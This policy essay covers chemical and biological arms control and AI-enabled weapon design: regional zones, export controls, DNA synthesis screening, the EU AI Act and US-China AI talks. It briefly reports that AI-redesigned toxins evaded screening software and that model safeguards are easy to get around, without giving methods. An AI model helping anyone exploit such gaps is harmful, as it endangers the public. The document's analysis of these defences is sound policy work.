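The governments probably gave up little by making these declarations, since none of them is known to have had a large chemical or biological arsenal. Chile's secret police had made small amounts of sarin under General Pinochet, who ruled until 1990. In 2013 a former head of Chile's public health institute disclosed that in 2008 her staff had found a store of botulinum toxin from the Pinochet years in the institute's basement, and had destroyed it. The civilian government that signed the Mendoza declaration may well have believed that it had no chemical or biological weapons to hide.

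Other governments have made similar mistakes. Opatowski notes that some states told fellow BWC members they had no biological weapons when only the foreign ministry had checked, and it may not have known what other parts of the government possessed. It is therefore useful for a government to search its own laboratories and military stores before it signs anything, even if no foreigners take part.

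### India's chemical weapons

On 19 August 1992, India and Pakistan signed a joint declaration on the complete prohibition of chemical weapons. They reaffirmed that neither possessed such weapons and undertook never to develop, produce, acquire or use them. They also promised to become original members of the CWC. They did not agree to declare their chemical plants or allow visits to them.

In June 1997, two months after the CWC came into force, India declared a stockpile of more than 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, almost all of it mustard gas, to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Either India already had the mustard gas in 1992 and its statement to Pakistan that it had no chemical weapons was false, or it made the gas afterwards and broke its undertaking not to produce any. The public record does not show which of these happened, or how much the diplomats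 who negotiated the 1992 declaration knew.

The 1992 declaration gave Pakistan no way to find out about India's thousand tonnes of mustard gas. Making and keeping that much requires a factory, storage sites and guards. A government that could hide all this from its main rival could also hide a file containing the design of a toxic molecule.

India declared the stockpile before OPCW inspectors arrived, so they did not discover it either. But the CWC had changed India's incentives. If India made a false declaration, a defector or foreign intelligence service might expose the stockpile, and another member might demand an inspection. An honest declaration had become much less damaging, because the CWC allows a state to join with existing weapons if it declares them and destroys them under supervision. India finished destroying its weapons by 2009. Under the 1992 declaration, admitting to the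 weapons would have meant admitting to a lie or a broken promise, with nothing in return.

Pledges like the 1992 declaration by India and Pakistan need someone to check them and a way for governments to correct false statements. A regional agreement could, for example, give each member a year to search its laboratories and report what it finds without penalty, as long as it then destroys anything forbidden. The 1992 declaration publicly committed both rivals to joining a treaty with inspectors, and both did join. But it gave Pakistan no sound basis for planning its defenses against chemical weapons.

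### The proposed Middle East zone

Iran and Egypt proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East in 1974. In 1990 the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak, proposed that the zone also exclude chemical and biological weapons. The wider proposal addressed fears on several sides, because Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons and Iraq had recently used gas on a large scale.

In 1995 the members of the NPT called for an "effectively verifiable" Middle East zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them. Arab governments regard this resolution as one of the conditions on which they agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely. Diplomats planned a conference on the zone for 2012 but never held it. In 2018 Arab states took the matter to the UN General Assembly, which set up a conference over the opposition of Israel and the United States. The conference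 meets for one week a year until it has completed a legally binding treaty, according to the text of the decision reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). It first met in November 2019.

The conference's 24 members are the 22 Arab League states, Iran and Israel. Five of them are among the eight states outside the BWC, and two, Egypt and Israel, are among the four outside the CWC. Egypt has long refused to join the CWC as long as Israel stays outside the NPT. A regional agreement that brought these states into the two conventions would be valuable even if it added no new rules.

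Israel has never attended the conference. Its governments have argued that the conference is designed to isolate Israel, and that disarmament should follow peace and mutual recognition. Arab governments reply that Israel's nuclear weapons are themselves an obstacle to peace.

In November 2025, 22 members attended the sixth session. UNIDIR's *Sixth Session of the Conference* lists Comoros as one of the two absent members. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East Zone* (2025) records that China, France, Russia and Britain observed, while the United States had still not attended any session. The nuclear and chemical inspection agencies sent representatives, but the small UN unit that supports the BWC was absent, which the members regretted. Biological weapons were therefore the only kind without an expert body present.

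Much of that session concerned promises by the nuclear powers not to attack the zone. The members want these promises to be unconditional and free of reservations. Judging by existing nuclear-weapon-free zones, they probably will not get this, since the nuclear powers attached reservations even in Latin America. The members also discussed how a state could ask another to clarify suspicious behaviour. Such a procedure would be just as useful for chemical and biological weapons.

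### The seventh session

Oman chaired the seventh session of the conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction in New York from 16 to 20 November 2026 (Oman Observer, *Oman chairs conference on ME zone free of WMD*, 2026). A working committee had met three times that year to prepare for it. Kuwait's ambassador said these meetings had covered obligations, prohibitions, declarations and verification (Kuwait News, 2026).

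The Russian delegate, Mikhail Ulyanov, called Israel's absence the main obstacle. According to the Iranian newspaper Javan (2026), he added that the absence of the United States was regrettable but made no practical difference. He is right about Israel but understates the importance of the United States, which has more influence over Israel than any other government. The members also want all five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States, to promise not to attack.

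Besides Israel's absence, another problem is that some of the states that do attend have recently fought each other. According to ABNA24's *Iran's UN envoy criticizes Western double standards over nuclear non-proliferation*, the envoy said that the United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear, chemical and biological facilities in June 2025 and February 2026. He condemned neighbouring countries for providing bases and defended Iran's strikes on American bases in the region. Kuwait's ambassador condemned the Iranian attacks on his country, other Gulf states and Jordan, and said that questions about Iran's nuclear programme remained unanswered.

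*Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Trends in the Middle East* (Leung, 2026) describes the proposed zone as the only comprehensive multilateral effort to deal with these weapons in the region. That may be a good reason to keep the conference going, but it is little evidence that the effort will succeed. Argentina and Brazil settled their main quarrel before they began inspecting each other, whereas several Middle Eastern governments would have to start inspections during or just after a war.

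### Chemical and biological checks in the Middle East

In May 2022 UNIDIR brought together 25 officials and experts to discuss the aspects of the zone that had received the least attention. Opatowski's 2023 report on the workshop describes the choices facing negotiators. The conference had already agreed on several chemical and biological prohibitions and a preliminary definition of permitted purposes at its second session. It had also noted that a new treaty should avoid duplicating existing inspections.

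For chemical weapons, Opatowski points to unused CWC provisions that let two or more members agree to verify the destruction of each other's chemical weapons and production plants. The OPCW would have to agree that the arrangement was as effective as its own verification, and would then audit it instead of repeating the work. Middle Eastern states that distrust the OPCW could send their own inspectors and go further than the OPCW does.

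These provisions would be most useful if a state such as Egypt or Israel joined the CWC and turned out to have weapons to destroy. They do not cover routine inspections of industry, so they would do little about someone who used an AI tool to design a new agent and made a few grams of it.

The choice is harder for biological weapons because the BWC has no inspection system to build on. Some participants thought that even a future global system might not suit the Middle East and could give false reassurance. They discussed inspector exchanges, voluntary visits and a requirement to share the yearly BWC reports.

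Reporting in the region is uneven. Opatowski counted the reports made between 2013 and June 2023 by the 18 prospective zone members that then belonged to the BWC:

| Record of reporting, 2013 to June 2023 | States |
|---|---|
| Every year | Jordan, Morocco, Qatar |
| Five to ten reports | Algeria, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Oman, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| One to three reports | Iran, Palestine, Tunisia, Yemen |
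| None | Bahrain, Kuwait, Mauritania, Sudan |

The governments made only one of these 93 reports public, Saudi Arabia's for 2021. BWC members can read the rest, but Egypt and Israel cannot, because they are outside the BWC. Sharing the reports among all the zone's members would be a modest first step and would also show governments which of their ministries hold the information that inspectors would later need.

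Participants disagreed about whether the zone should cover laboratory safety and private attackers. A narrow treaty between states would be easier to conclude, and some feared that a wider one would never be finished. But AI matters most for private attackers, so a treaty that left them out would miss much of the new risk. One compromise would be a short treaty on state weapons and a separate programme of police and laboratory cooperation, which could start earlier.

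### Regional cooperation without a ban

The European Union has funded its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) Centres of Excellence since 2010. The centres are a network of officials, not laboratories. More than 60 partner countries take part through eight regional offices, including ones for the Middle East, the Gulf and North Africa. Each country forms a team from several ministries, assesses its weaknesses and draws up a plan, and the EU pays for training and equipment.

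Participants in the UNIDIR workshop suggested connecting this network with the OPCW so that police and customs officers could report suspicious chemical shipments. The EU also paid for Opatowski's report, which may help explain its favourable view of the centres. Still, using an existing network makes sense because officials who already know each other can exchange warnings long before their governments agree on a treaty.

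Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, has run an initiative since 2019 to prevent accidents with dangerous organisms (biosafety) and their theft and misuse (biosecurity). The agency trains specialists and has drawn up a model legal framework for handling dangerous pathogens. Governments can adapt the framework to their own legal systems, but the agency cannot make them adopt it, nor can it punish a laboratory that ignores it.

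In South-East Asia, more of the cooperation on AI is still at the proposal stage. *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence* (Trajano, Jeselyn and Caballero-Anthony, 2025), a report for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, recommends that ASEAN discuss AI risks through its health bodies and a planned biosafety network. It also recommends common principles for AI, technical training, voluntary industry rules and a larger role for scientists and companies.

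| Organisation | Already running | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| EU CBRN Centres of Excellence | National assessments and plans, training, equipment | Closer links with the OPCW in the Middle East |
| Africa CDC | Training for specialists, a model legal framework | Adoption of the framework by more governments |
| ASEAN | Health cooperation, a leaders' declaration on biosafety and biosecurity from 2024 | A biosafety and biosecurity network (still unestablished in December 2025), regular talks on AI, common principles |

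The most useful idea in the RSIS report, by Trajano and colleagues, is that ASEAN members should be open about the sources, methods and limits of any AI they use to track disease or trace an attack. Suppose one government's software linked an outbreak to a laboratory in a neighbouring country. If both governments had agreed in advance what information to share, the neighbour could check the data before the accusation became a public dispute.

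The case for voluntary industry rules is less convincing. Singapore's biorisk association has a code of conduct for life scientists, which may help careful people avoid mistakes, but someone planning an attack will ignore it. A regional code would also not bind the American and Chinese companies that make many of the AI models South-East Asians use.

Trajano and colleagues prefer transparency to verification. That suits ASEAN, whose governments work by consensus and dislike interfering in each other's affairs. But governments can make false declarations, as India did in 1992 when it told Pakistan that it had no chemical weapons. Transparency reassures other states only if they can check a government's statements against other evidence, such as trade records or what visitors see.

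### Applying the parts of a nuclear zone to AI

A nuclear-weapon-free zone depends on an agreed definition of the weapon, a territory with borders, material that inspectors can count, sites that members declare, and promises from nuclear powers outside the region. AI models that people can use from anywhere undermine some of these conditions much more than others.

A treaty banning dangerous AI models would be difficult to write because negotiators would have to define "dangerous". The Treaty of Tlatelolco defines a nuclear weapon mainly by what it can physically do. Negotiators could define a dangerous AI model by the computing power used to train it, but this would miss specialised biological design tools, many of which need far less computing power than the largest chatbots. They could instead test what a model knows about weapons, but the result would depend on the questions and on whether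 the safeguards were switched on, and users can retrain an open-weight model after it has passed. A treaty could still ban the use of any model to develop a chemical or biological weapon, but the BWC and the CWC already ban that.

Regional bans are much less effective against software than against foreign warheads, which a government can keep off its soil because they have a physical location. If a region banned the hosting of certain models, companies would move their servers elsewhere, and people in the region could still use the models over the internet. Blocking access would stop some of them, but not those who had already downloaded a copy. A regional ban could still govern the people, laboratories and materials within the region. It should also cover what local companies supply to foreign customers, which West Germany's 1954 promise did not.

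Counting fails completely for files, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original behind. For a company with one model on its servers, the nuclear inspectors' formula gives:

Unaccounted for = 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector checking for missing material would find none even if someone had made a thousand copies. Inspectors could count the advanced chips that companies use to train the largest models. But a chip count only measures how much computing a site can do, not what the chips are used for, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

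AI weakens site declarations much less, because a weapon still has to be made somewhere. A region could require its members to declare every laboratory that handles the most dangerous pathogens, every supplier of custom DNA and every cloud laboratory. It could do this without waiting for changes to the CWC or the BWC, and could require declarations below the CWC's tonnage thresholds. Inspectors would check buildings, staff and order books, which they already know how to do. Like any declaration system, this one would miss secret laboratories.

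A promise by foreign powers not to attack the zone with chemical or biological weapons would add little, because nearly all of them have already renounced these weapons everywhere. The region would gain more if the states where the leading AI companies are based promised to preserve records when a member reports a suspected plot, answer requests for evidence within a fixed number of days, and warn the region when a company finds that someone there is trying to make a weapon.

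The United States and China would be the most important guarantors. They might accept such a protocol more easily than a promise about nuclear war, since it would not limit their armed forces and could give them early warning of threats against them. They would probably insist on exceptions for intelligence and trade secrets, and the protocol would cover only models that companies host. Even so, it would be more precise than the CWC's duty to give "appropriate" legal assistance.

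### Laws and peer review

Shared laws would help most when a case crosses borders within the region. Suppose a man in one member state uses a model hosted in another to design a poison. If both states make it a crime to design a chemical weapon, neither can refuse to help on the ground that his act is legal there. They could also agree that the state where the user was may prosecute first, and that companies must keep the relevant records once the police ask. A region whose members all use foreign models would need similar agreements with the states that host those models.

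Peer review lets experts from several countries examine how one government carries out its obligations. Morocco held a peer review on the BWC in 2017. Its officials explained their laboratory rules to foreign experts, who then visited several facilities. Opatowski mentions an Israeli exercise in 2009 on responding to a biological emergency, which 70 foreign observers attended. Israel has therefore been willing to show its neighbours and others some of its preparations, even though it stays away from the conference on the zone.

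Peer review will rarely uncover a secret weapons programme, because the host country chooses what reviewers see. It is better at finding unintentional weaknesses, such as a university that does not know which toxins are in its freezers. Reviewers could also ask whether the country's laws cover AI-assisted design, and whether anyone in the government would know what to do if an AI company reported a suspicious user.

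### Shared laboratories and warnings

Shared laboratories would help countries that cannot identify an unusual germ or toxin themselves. A regional laboratory could keep expensive equipment and trained staff ready for all its members. Neighbours might not trust a result from a laboratory on a rival's territory, so the members could split each sample between two laboratories in different states. They should probably avoid keeping large collections of dangerous organisms in one place, because an accident or theft there would do more damage.

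The World Health Organization's rules already require states to report outbreaks that might become an international emergency. At relatively low cost, a regional agreement could also require members to notify each other of laboratory accidents, stolen materials, and customers whom suppliers have refused because of suspicious orders. Sharing refusals matters because a customer refused in one country can try another. Members would need to protect people who turned out to be innocent and delete their names after a set time.

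India and Pakistan have a useful exchange of this type in the nuclear field. Every January since 1992, through repeated crises, they have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations under an agreement not to attack them. The arrangement does not verify what happens inside the installations. It has probably lasted because each side gets some protection in return for its list.

A similar bargain might suit the Middle East, where Iran complains of attacks on its biological and chemical facilities. Governments could declare their main medical and biological laboratories in return for a promise from the others not to attack those sites. A government could hide weapons work in a protected laboratory, so the protection should depend on allowing visits. Israel would also have to join, or the promise would not cover the attacks that concern Iran most.

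### Visits and joint requests for inspection

Neighbouring countries could visit each other's laboratories, following the example of the nuclear inspections between Argentina and Brazil. A microbiologist from a neighbouring country with similar laboratories would notice if a vaccine institute had far more animals, waste or security than its work required. At a cloud laboratory, visitors could compare a sample of orders with the customers' identities and the materials delivered. They would not need to examine the AI model that produced an order. But governments that still expect to fight each other would worry that visitors were choosing targets.

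Countries in a region could also agree to request inspections jointly. They would then share the risks that have kept any single CWC member from demanding a challenge inspection. They could agree, for instance, that if a member did not answer a serious question within 30 days, the others would request a challenge inspection as a matter of routine. This would make the request look less like an extreme accusation by one enemy.

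The members would have to decide in advance how many of them must join a request for an inspection. If everyone except the suspect had to agree, the suspect's closest ally could block a request. If any three members could make one, it would be harder to block, although three hostile neighbours might abuse the rule. The OPCW's Executive Council could still stop a frivolous request. No equivalent inspection exists for biological weapons, so the members would have to create their own right of entry.

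## Controls on exporters, DNA suppliers and AI developers

Governments that cannot agree on inspections of each other's laboratories can still control what their own companies sell. Export licences, checks on DNA orders and safety rules for AI models all place duties on suppliers, so they can work even when nobody knows where someone intends to make a weapon. However, a buyer may need only one supplier outside the rules to get around them.

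### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, two months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries. Khan had worked through private companies and middlemen, whom the weapons treaties did not bind directly. The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including the few that are not parties to the chemical and biological weapons conventions.

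The resolution forbids states from helping private actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must pass and enforce laws that prohibit private actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using such weapons. They must also control related materials through accounting, physical security, border checks and export licensing.

The resolution's definition of related materials includes technology that someone could use to design a weapon, as long as a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or the state's own control list covers it. No government has to put AI models on its control list, but if one listed certain models, the resolution would arguably require it to control them properly.

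A committee of the Council's 15 members oversees the resolution with the help of a small group of experts. They record each state's laws and put governments that need assistance in touch with donors. The committee cannot punish a state whose laws are weak, and the resolution asks only for "appropriate effective" measures, which leaves governments a lot of discretion. A state can have a good export law but only a handful of officials who can recognize a fermenter.

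### How the Australia Group works

In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Western governments then found that their companies had sold Iraq many of the materials. They also found that each country controlled different chemicals, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia invited other exporting countries to compare their controls, and they first met in Brussels in 1985.

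The Australia Group has 43 members, including the European Union but not China or Russia. It has no treaty. Its members agree by consensus on common lists of chemical precursors, pathogens, toxins and equipment, and each member then writes these lists into its own law.

A company that wants to sell a large fermenter abroad needs a licence if the model is on the list. Officials look at the buyer, the stated use and any intelligence they have, and can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. A government that refuses tells the other members, who agree not to approve essentially the same sale for three years without first consulting that government. Members also apply the general purpose criterion to trade through "catch-all" rules, which require a licence even for an unlisted item if the company knows, or officials have told it, that the buyer may want the item for a weapon.

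Suppliers who knowingly contribute to a weapons programme can face prison as well as a refused licence. In 2005 a Dutch court sentenced the businessman Frans van Anraat to 15 years for complicity in war crimes because he had sold Iraq chemicals that he knew it would use to make poison gas. The case depended on that knowledge, and an AI company with millions of anonymous users will rarely know that one of them is making a weapon.

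### The complaint of importing states

Iran and several other developing countries have long argued that the Australia Group violates the two conventions, which promise their members access to chemistry and biology for peaceful purposes. Manufacturers also use the listed equipment to make vaccines, medicines and animal feed. The group's members, mostly rich countries, decide in private who may buy it, and the buyers have no vote. This complaint also underlies the dispute over sanctions in the Biological Weapons Convention talks.

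Exporting governments reply that a licence requirement is not a ban, that officials approve most applications, and that the conventions forbid members to help anyone acquire these weapons. The last point is right, and a state that has promised not to assist a weapons programme has good reason to check what its companies ship. But this does not answer the complaint about procedure. An official who refuses a sale because of secret intelligence usually cannot explain why, so an honest buyer cannot correct a mistake. With little extra work, exporting governments could give refused buyers at least a general reason and a second review by different officials.

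India criticised the Australia Group for years, then aligned its export control lists with the group's and joined in 2018. Given its large drug industry, India evidently decided that it was better off helping to write the lists. Not every country has that option, because existing members decide by consensus whom to admit.

### Software and know-how

The Australia Group's lists cover some software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Members have added DNA synthesiser software that can design working genetic elements from digital sequence data, and the United States put this control into its regulations in 2021. Exporters need a licence to send controlled information abroad, whether on a disc or by email.

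These controls exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, because governments did not want to require a licence for every journal article. The exemption is sensible, but it leaves models that anyone can download largely outside the controls. A general chatbot also falls outside them because it was not built specifically for listed equipment.

In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but exempted open-weight ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule within months. Washington has since concentrated on hardware. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military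 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The aim is to keep America's lead in AI, not to prevent biological weapons, but the measure shows that export controls can cover customers who use equipment remotely. Governments would need the same approach to control foreign customers' use of cloud laboratories.

### How a DNA supplier checks an order

Biologists who need a particular piece of DNA usually send the sequence as a text file to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. Synthesis screening means checking such orders before filling them. A careful supplier goes through these steps:

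1. The customer uploads the sequence and gives a name, an institution and a delivery address.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
3. The supplier checks whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a plausible reason for the order.
4. If the software raises a flag, a specialist decides whether the match matters, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones.
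5. The supplier fills the order, asks for more information or refuses, and may report the case to the authorities.

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that screening customers is harder than screening the sequences they order. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could order the same sequence, and the software would return the same result for both.

AI also makes the sequence check harder. Screening software traditionally looks for resemblance to known threats, but an AI design tool can propose a protein with the same function and a rather different sequence. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that some redesigned toxins had passed existing screening software. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated programs caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to function.

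American officials had planned to change their DNA screening standard on 13 October 2026, from testing whether a sequence resembles known dangerous ones to testing what it does. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had still not appeared. The delay was at least partly technical. A computer can measure exactly how closely two sequences match, but it can only predict what an unfamiliar sequence does in a living body, and a cautious supplier will delay a lot of ordinary research.

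### The law in four jurisdictions

The United States replaced its old framework on 5 November 2026 with a policy known as NSTM-6. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of the genetic code), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

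Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test suppliers itself rather than rely on their assurances. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines will have to block any job that verified software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under set conditions. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

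All of these penalties depend on federal funding. The policy does not bind private companies and individuals who take no federal money, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also rewrite the policy. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would put screening into law, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge them into one bill that covers every supplier, whoever its customers are.

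| Jurisdiction | Position in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 binds federally funded buyers, with full force from October 2027 | Privately funded buyers |
| European Union | The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, from December 2025, would require screening | It binds no one until the Parliament and member governments adopt it |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance from October 2024 asks suppliers to screen | The guidance is voluntary |
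| China | No national duty to screen, though some large suppliers do so voluntarily | Suppliers that choose not to |

China's position matters a great deal because the country has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. Two of the largest Chinese-linked companies, BGI and GenScript, belong to an international industry group whose members promise to screen both orders and customers. China also has a Biosecurity Law with passages that its government could read as calling for screening. In ChinaTalk's view, China has an advantage in checking customers because the state already verifies the identity of most of its population. That is probably true, though many other countries would not want to adopt such a system.

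### Why one supplier is enough

Suppose that 80 percent of suppliers screen and that they catch 95 percent of the orders they should stop. If a buyer picks a supplier at random, the chance that someone stops the order is:

0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

Screening stops 76 percent of dangerous orders from buyers who do not know which companies screen. These buyers are worth stopping because they include careless researchers and impulsive or poorly informed attackers. A determined buyer, however, will look for a supplier that does not screen. If he finds one, nothing will stop him at this stage, however well the other suppliers screen.

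The real figures are less certain than the calculation suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that suppliers who screen voluntarily account for roughly 80 percent of global capacity, not 80 percent of companies. If many small firms hold the rest, well over a fifth of suppliers may not screen. A refusal also helps much less if nobody reports it. If each order has a 76 percent chance of being refused, a buyer who places three independent orders at random has a 56 percent chance that at least one goes through (1 − 0.76³). This is a good argument for the American rule that flagged orders go directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

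Now suppose that one region makes screening compulsory, and that half of the non-screening suppliers are based there. The share of suppliers that screen rises to 90 percent. The table compares this with wider rules, assuming that suppliers obey them:

| Rule | Random order stopped | Order stopped if the buyer seeks out a supplier that does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| None (80 percent screen voluntarily) | 76% | 0% |
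| Applies to suppliers based in the region | 85.5% | 0% |
| Applies to everyone who sells into the region | 95% of orders delivered there | 95% there, 0% elsewhere |
| Applies to suppliers worldwide | 95% | 95% |

A region that regulates only its own suppliers raises the average standard of screening but gets no protection against the most dangerous buyers, who can order from abroad. Regulating access to its market works better, because foreign companies that want customers there must then screen as well. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) notes that American market-access rules could spread screening abroad in this way without a treaty. This approach depends on a large market, since a company might give up sales to a small country rather than change its procedures. A company might also screen only the orders that go to the regulated market. Customs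 checks cannot replace screening, because a small tube of DNA looks like any other laboratory parcel.

Large companies can spread the cost of screening over many orders and have reputations to protect, while a small company may survive by being cheaper. According to the American policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. This weakens ChinaTalk's argument that the cost cannot be a serious burden because so many large companies already accept it. A better argument is that the losses from even a small outbreak would far exceed the cost of screening. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, estimates that every pound Britain spends on screening would avert £3.50 in losses, although any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is.

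### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI developers. Its AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, so American and Chinese developers must meet its conditions if they want European customers. The Act sets terms for doing business in a territory, whereas a nuclear-weapon-free zone bans nuclear weapons from one.

The Act's strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add others. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

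A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives details. It names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four kinds that every signatory must examine. In practice, a company has to:

- decide in advance which abilities would be unacceptable, for example a substantial lowering of the barriers to making a weapon
- test the model for those abilities before release, normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff
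- add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable, or hold the model back
- send the Commission's AI Office a report on what it found, and keep watching after release.

Companies still set their own thresholds, as Anthropic does for its CB-1 and CB-2 categories, though the AI Office can now question those thresholds. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025. Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

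Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, examine a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider in the first few months, which is unsurprising because it must first gather evidence and hear the provider's side. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

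The Act has two important gaps for chemical and biological weapons. It regulates general-purpose models, so its strictest duties probably do not apply to many specialised biological design tools, even though some of these could contribute more to the design of a new agent than a chatbot could. It also excludes AI that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a state that built a model for a secret weapons programme would not violate the Act, though it would violate the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention.

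Governments also discuss military AI in other forums, which have produced less. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 63 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI (Palayer and Bruun, 2025, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The document calls for keeping AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but it is not binding. China, India and Israel attended without endorsing it, and the hosts did not invite Russia.

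### What developers do themselves

Most safeguards on current models began as company policy. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters on users' prompts and the models' answers. They also have staff or software look for patterns across conversations and close suspicious accounts. Some companies give vetted scientists wider access, because vaccine researchers, for example, have good reasons to ask questions that would be alarming from a stranger.

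Errors occur at each of these layers. ChinaTalk says model safeguards are easy to get around and also obstruct harmless work. The article reports that Anthropic's filters hampered its own research by repeatedly passing questions to a weaker model. A company can reduce such errors by spending more on review, but it will always have to choose between frustrating biologists and letting some dangerous requests through, and it may lose the biologists' business to a more permissive competitor.

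Laws can reduce this pressure by holding all developers to the same rules. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that their models help people make chemical or biological weapons. The state can fine a company that does not follow its plan. Each plan must cover risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessments, among other things, but the law leaves open how demanding these must be, so a developer can write a modest plan that is easy to follow.

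In June 2026, according to Semafor, the heads of three rival companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, jointly called for laws to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons. They warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions in biotechnology. A 2025 test of written questions about laboratory problems gives this claim some support. An OpenAI model scored about 44 percent, against 22 percent for virologists answering in their own specialities. But the Boston trial showed that answering written questions well can be very different from getting results in the laboratory.

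The open letter, as ChinaTalk describes it, asked the United States to require DNA and RNA suppliers to screen their orders. Three AI companies were therefore asking for a law that would mainly bind another industry. Screening is a good idea regardless of who proposes it, and it can catch a design from any model, including one with no safeguards. But it does nothing about chemical weapons, and the law would not require the three companies to test their models or report suspicious users.

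### Government institutes that test models

Outside the EU, most governments that examine advanced models depend on the companies' cooperation. Britain set up the first state institute to examine them in 2023, and the United States soon followed. In November 2024 ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, launched an international network of these institutes. The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name and describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

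The institutes can employ people with security clearances, so they can test a model's knowledge of weapons in ways that a company or university may not. They also compare methods, which makes it less likely that a model passes in one country and fails in another only because the tests differ. This matters most for smaller states, which cannot afford such tests but need to know whether to believe the results.

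The network has no power to require access to a model or delay its release. Semafor reports that US President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for safety inspection. China does not belong to the network, and several of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the institutes can test those models only after their public release unless the developer offers earlier access.

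### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have tried to discuss its dangers before. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the effort to a 2023 meeting near San Francisco. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought Beijing saw any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". Importing countries make much the same objection to the Australia Group. The US and China still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

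The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing AI talks with China. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, changed minds in Washington and Beijing in the spring of 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, though it was the first only in the new series of talks.

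Later that week, the United States and China put the arrangement in writing. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The two governments set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Neither quoted passage mentions biological or chemical weapons.

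The incident channel could be useful against a biological plot, depending on what counts as an incident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA there were two kinds to consider: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. A warning that someone is using a model to plan a biological attack would fit the second. Most of the experts' examples concerned hacking, such as an AI system that breaks into computers in the other country or shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident has to be before they tell the other side.

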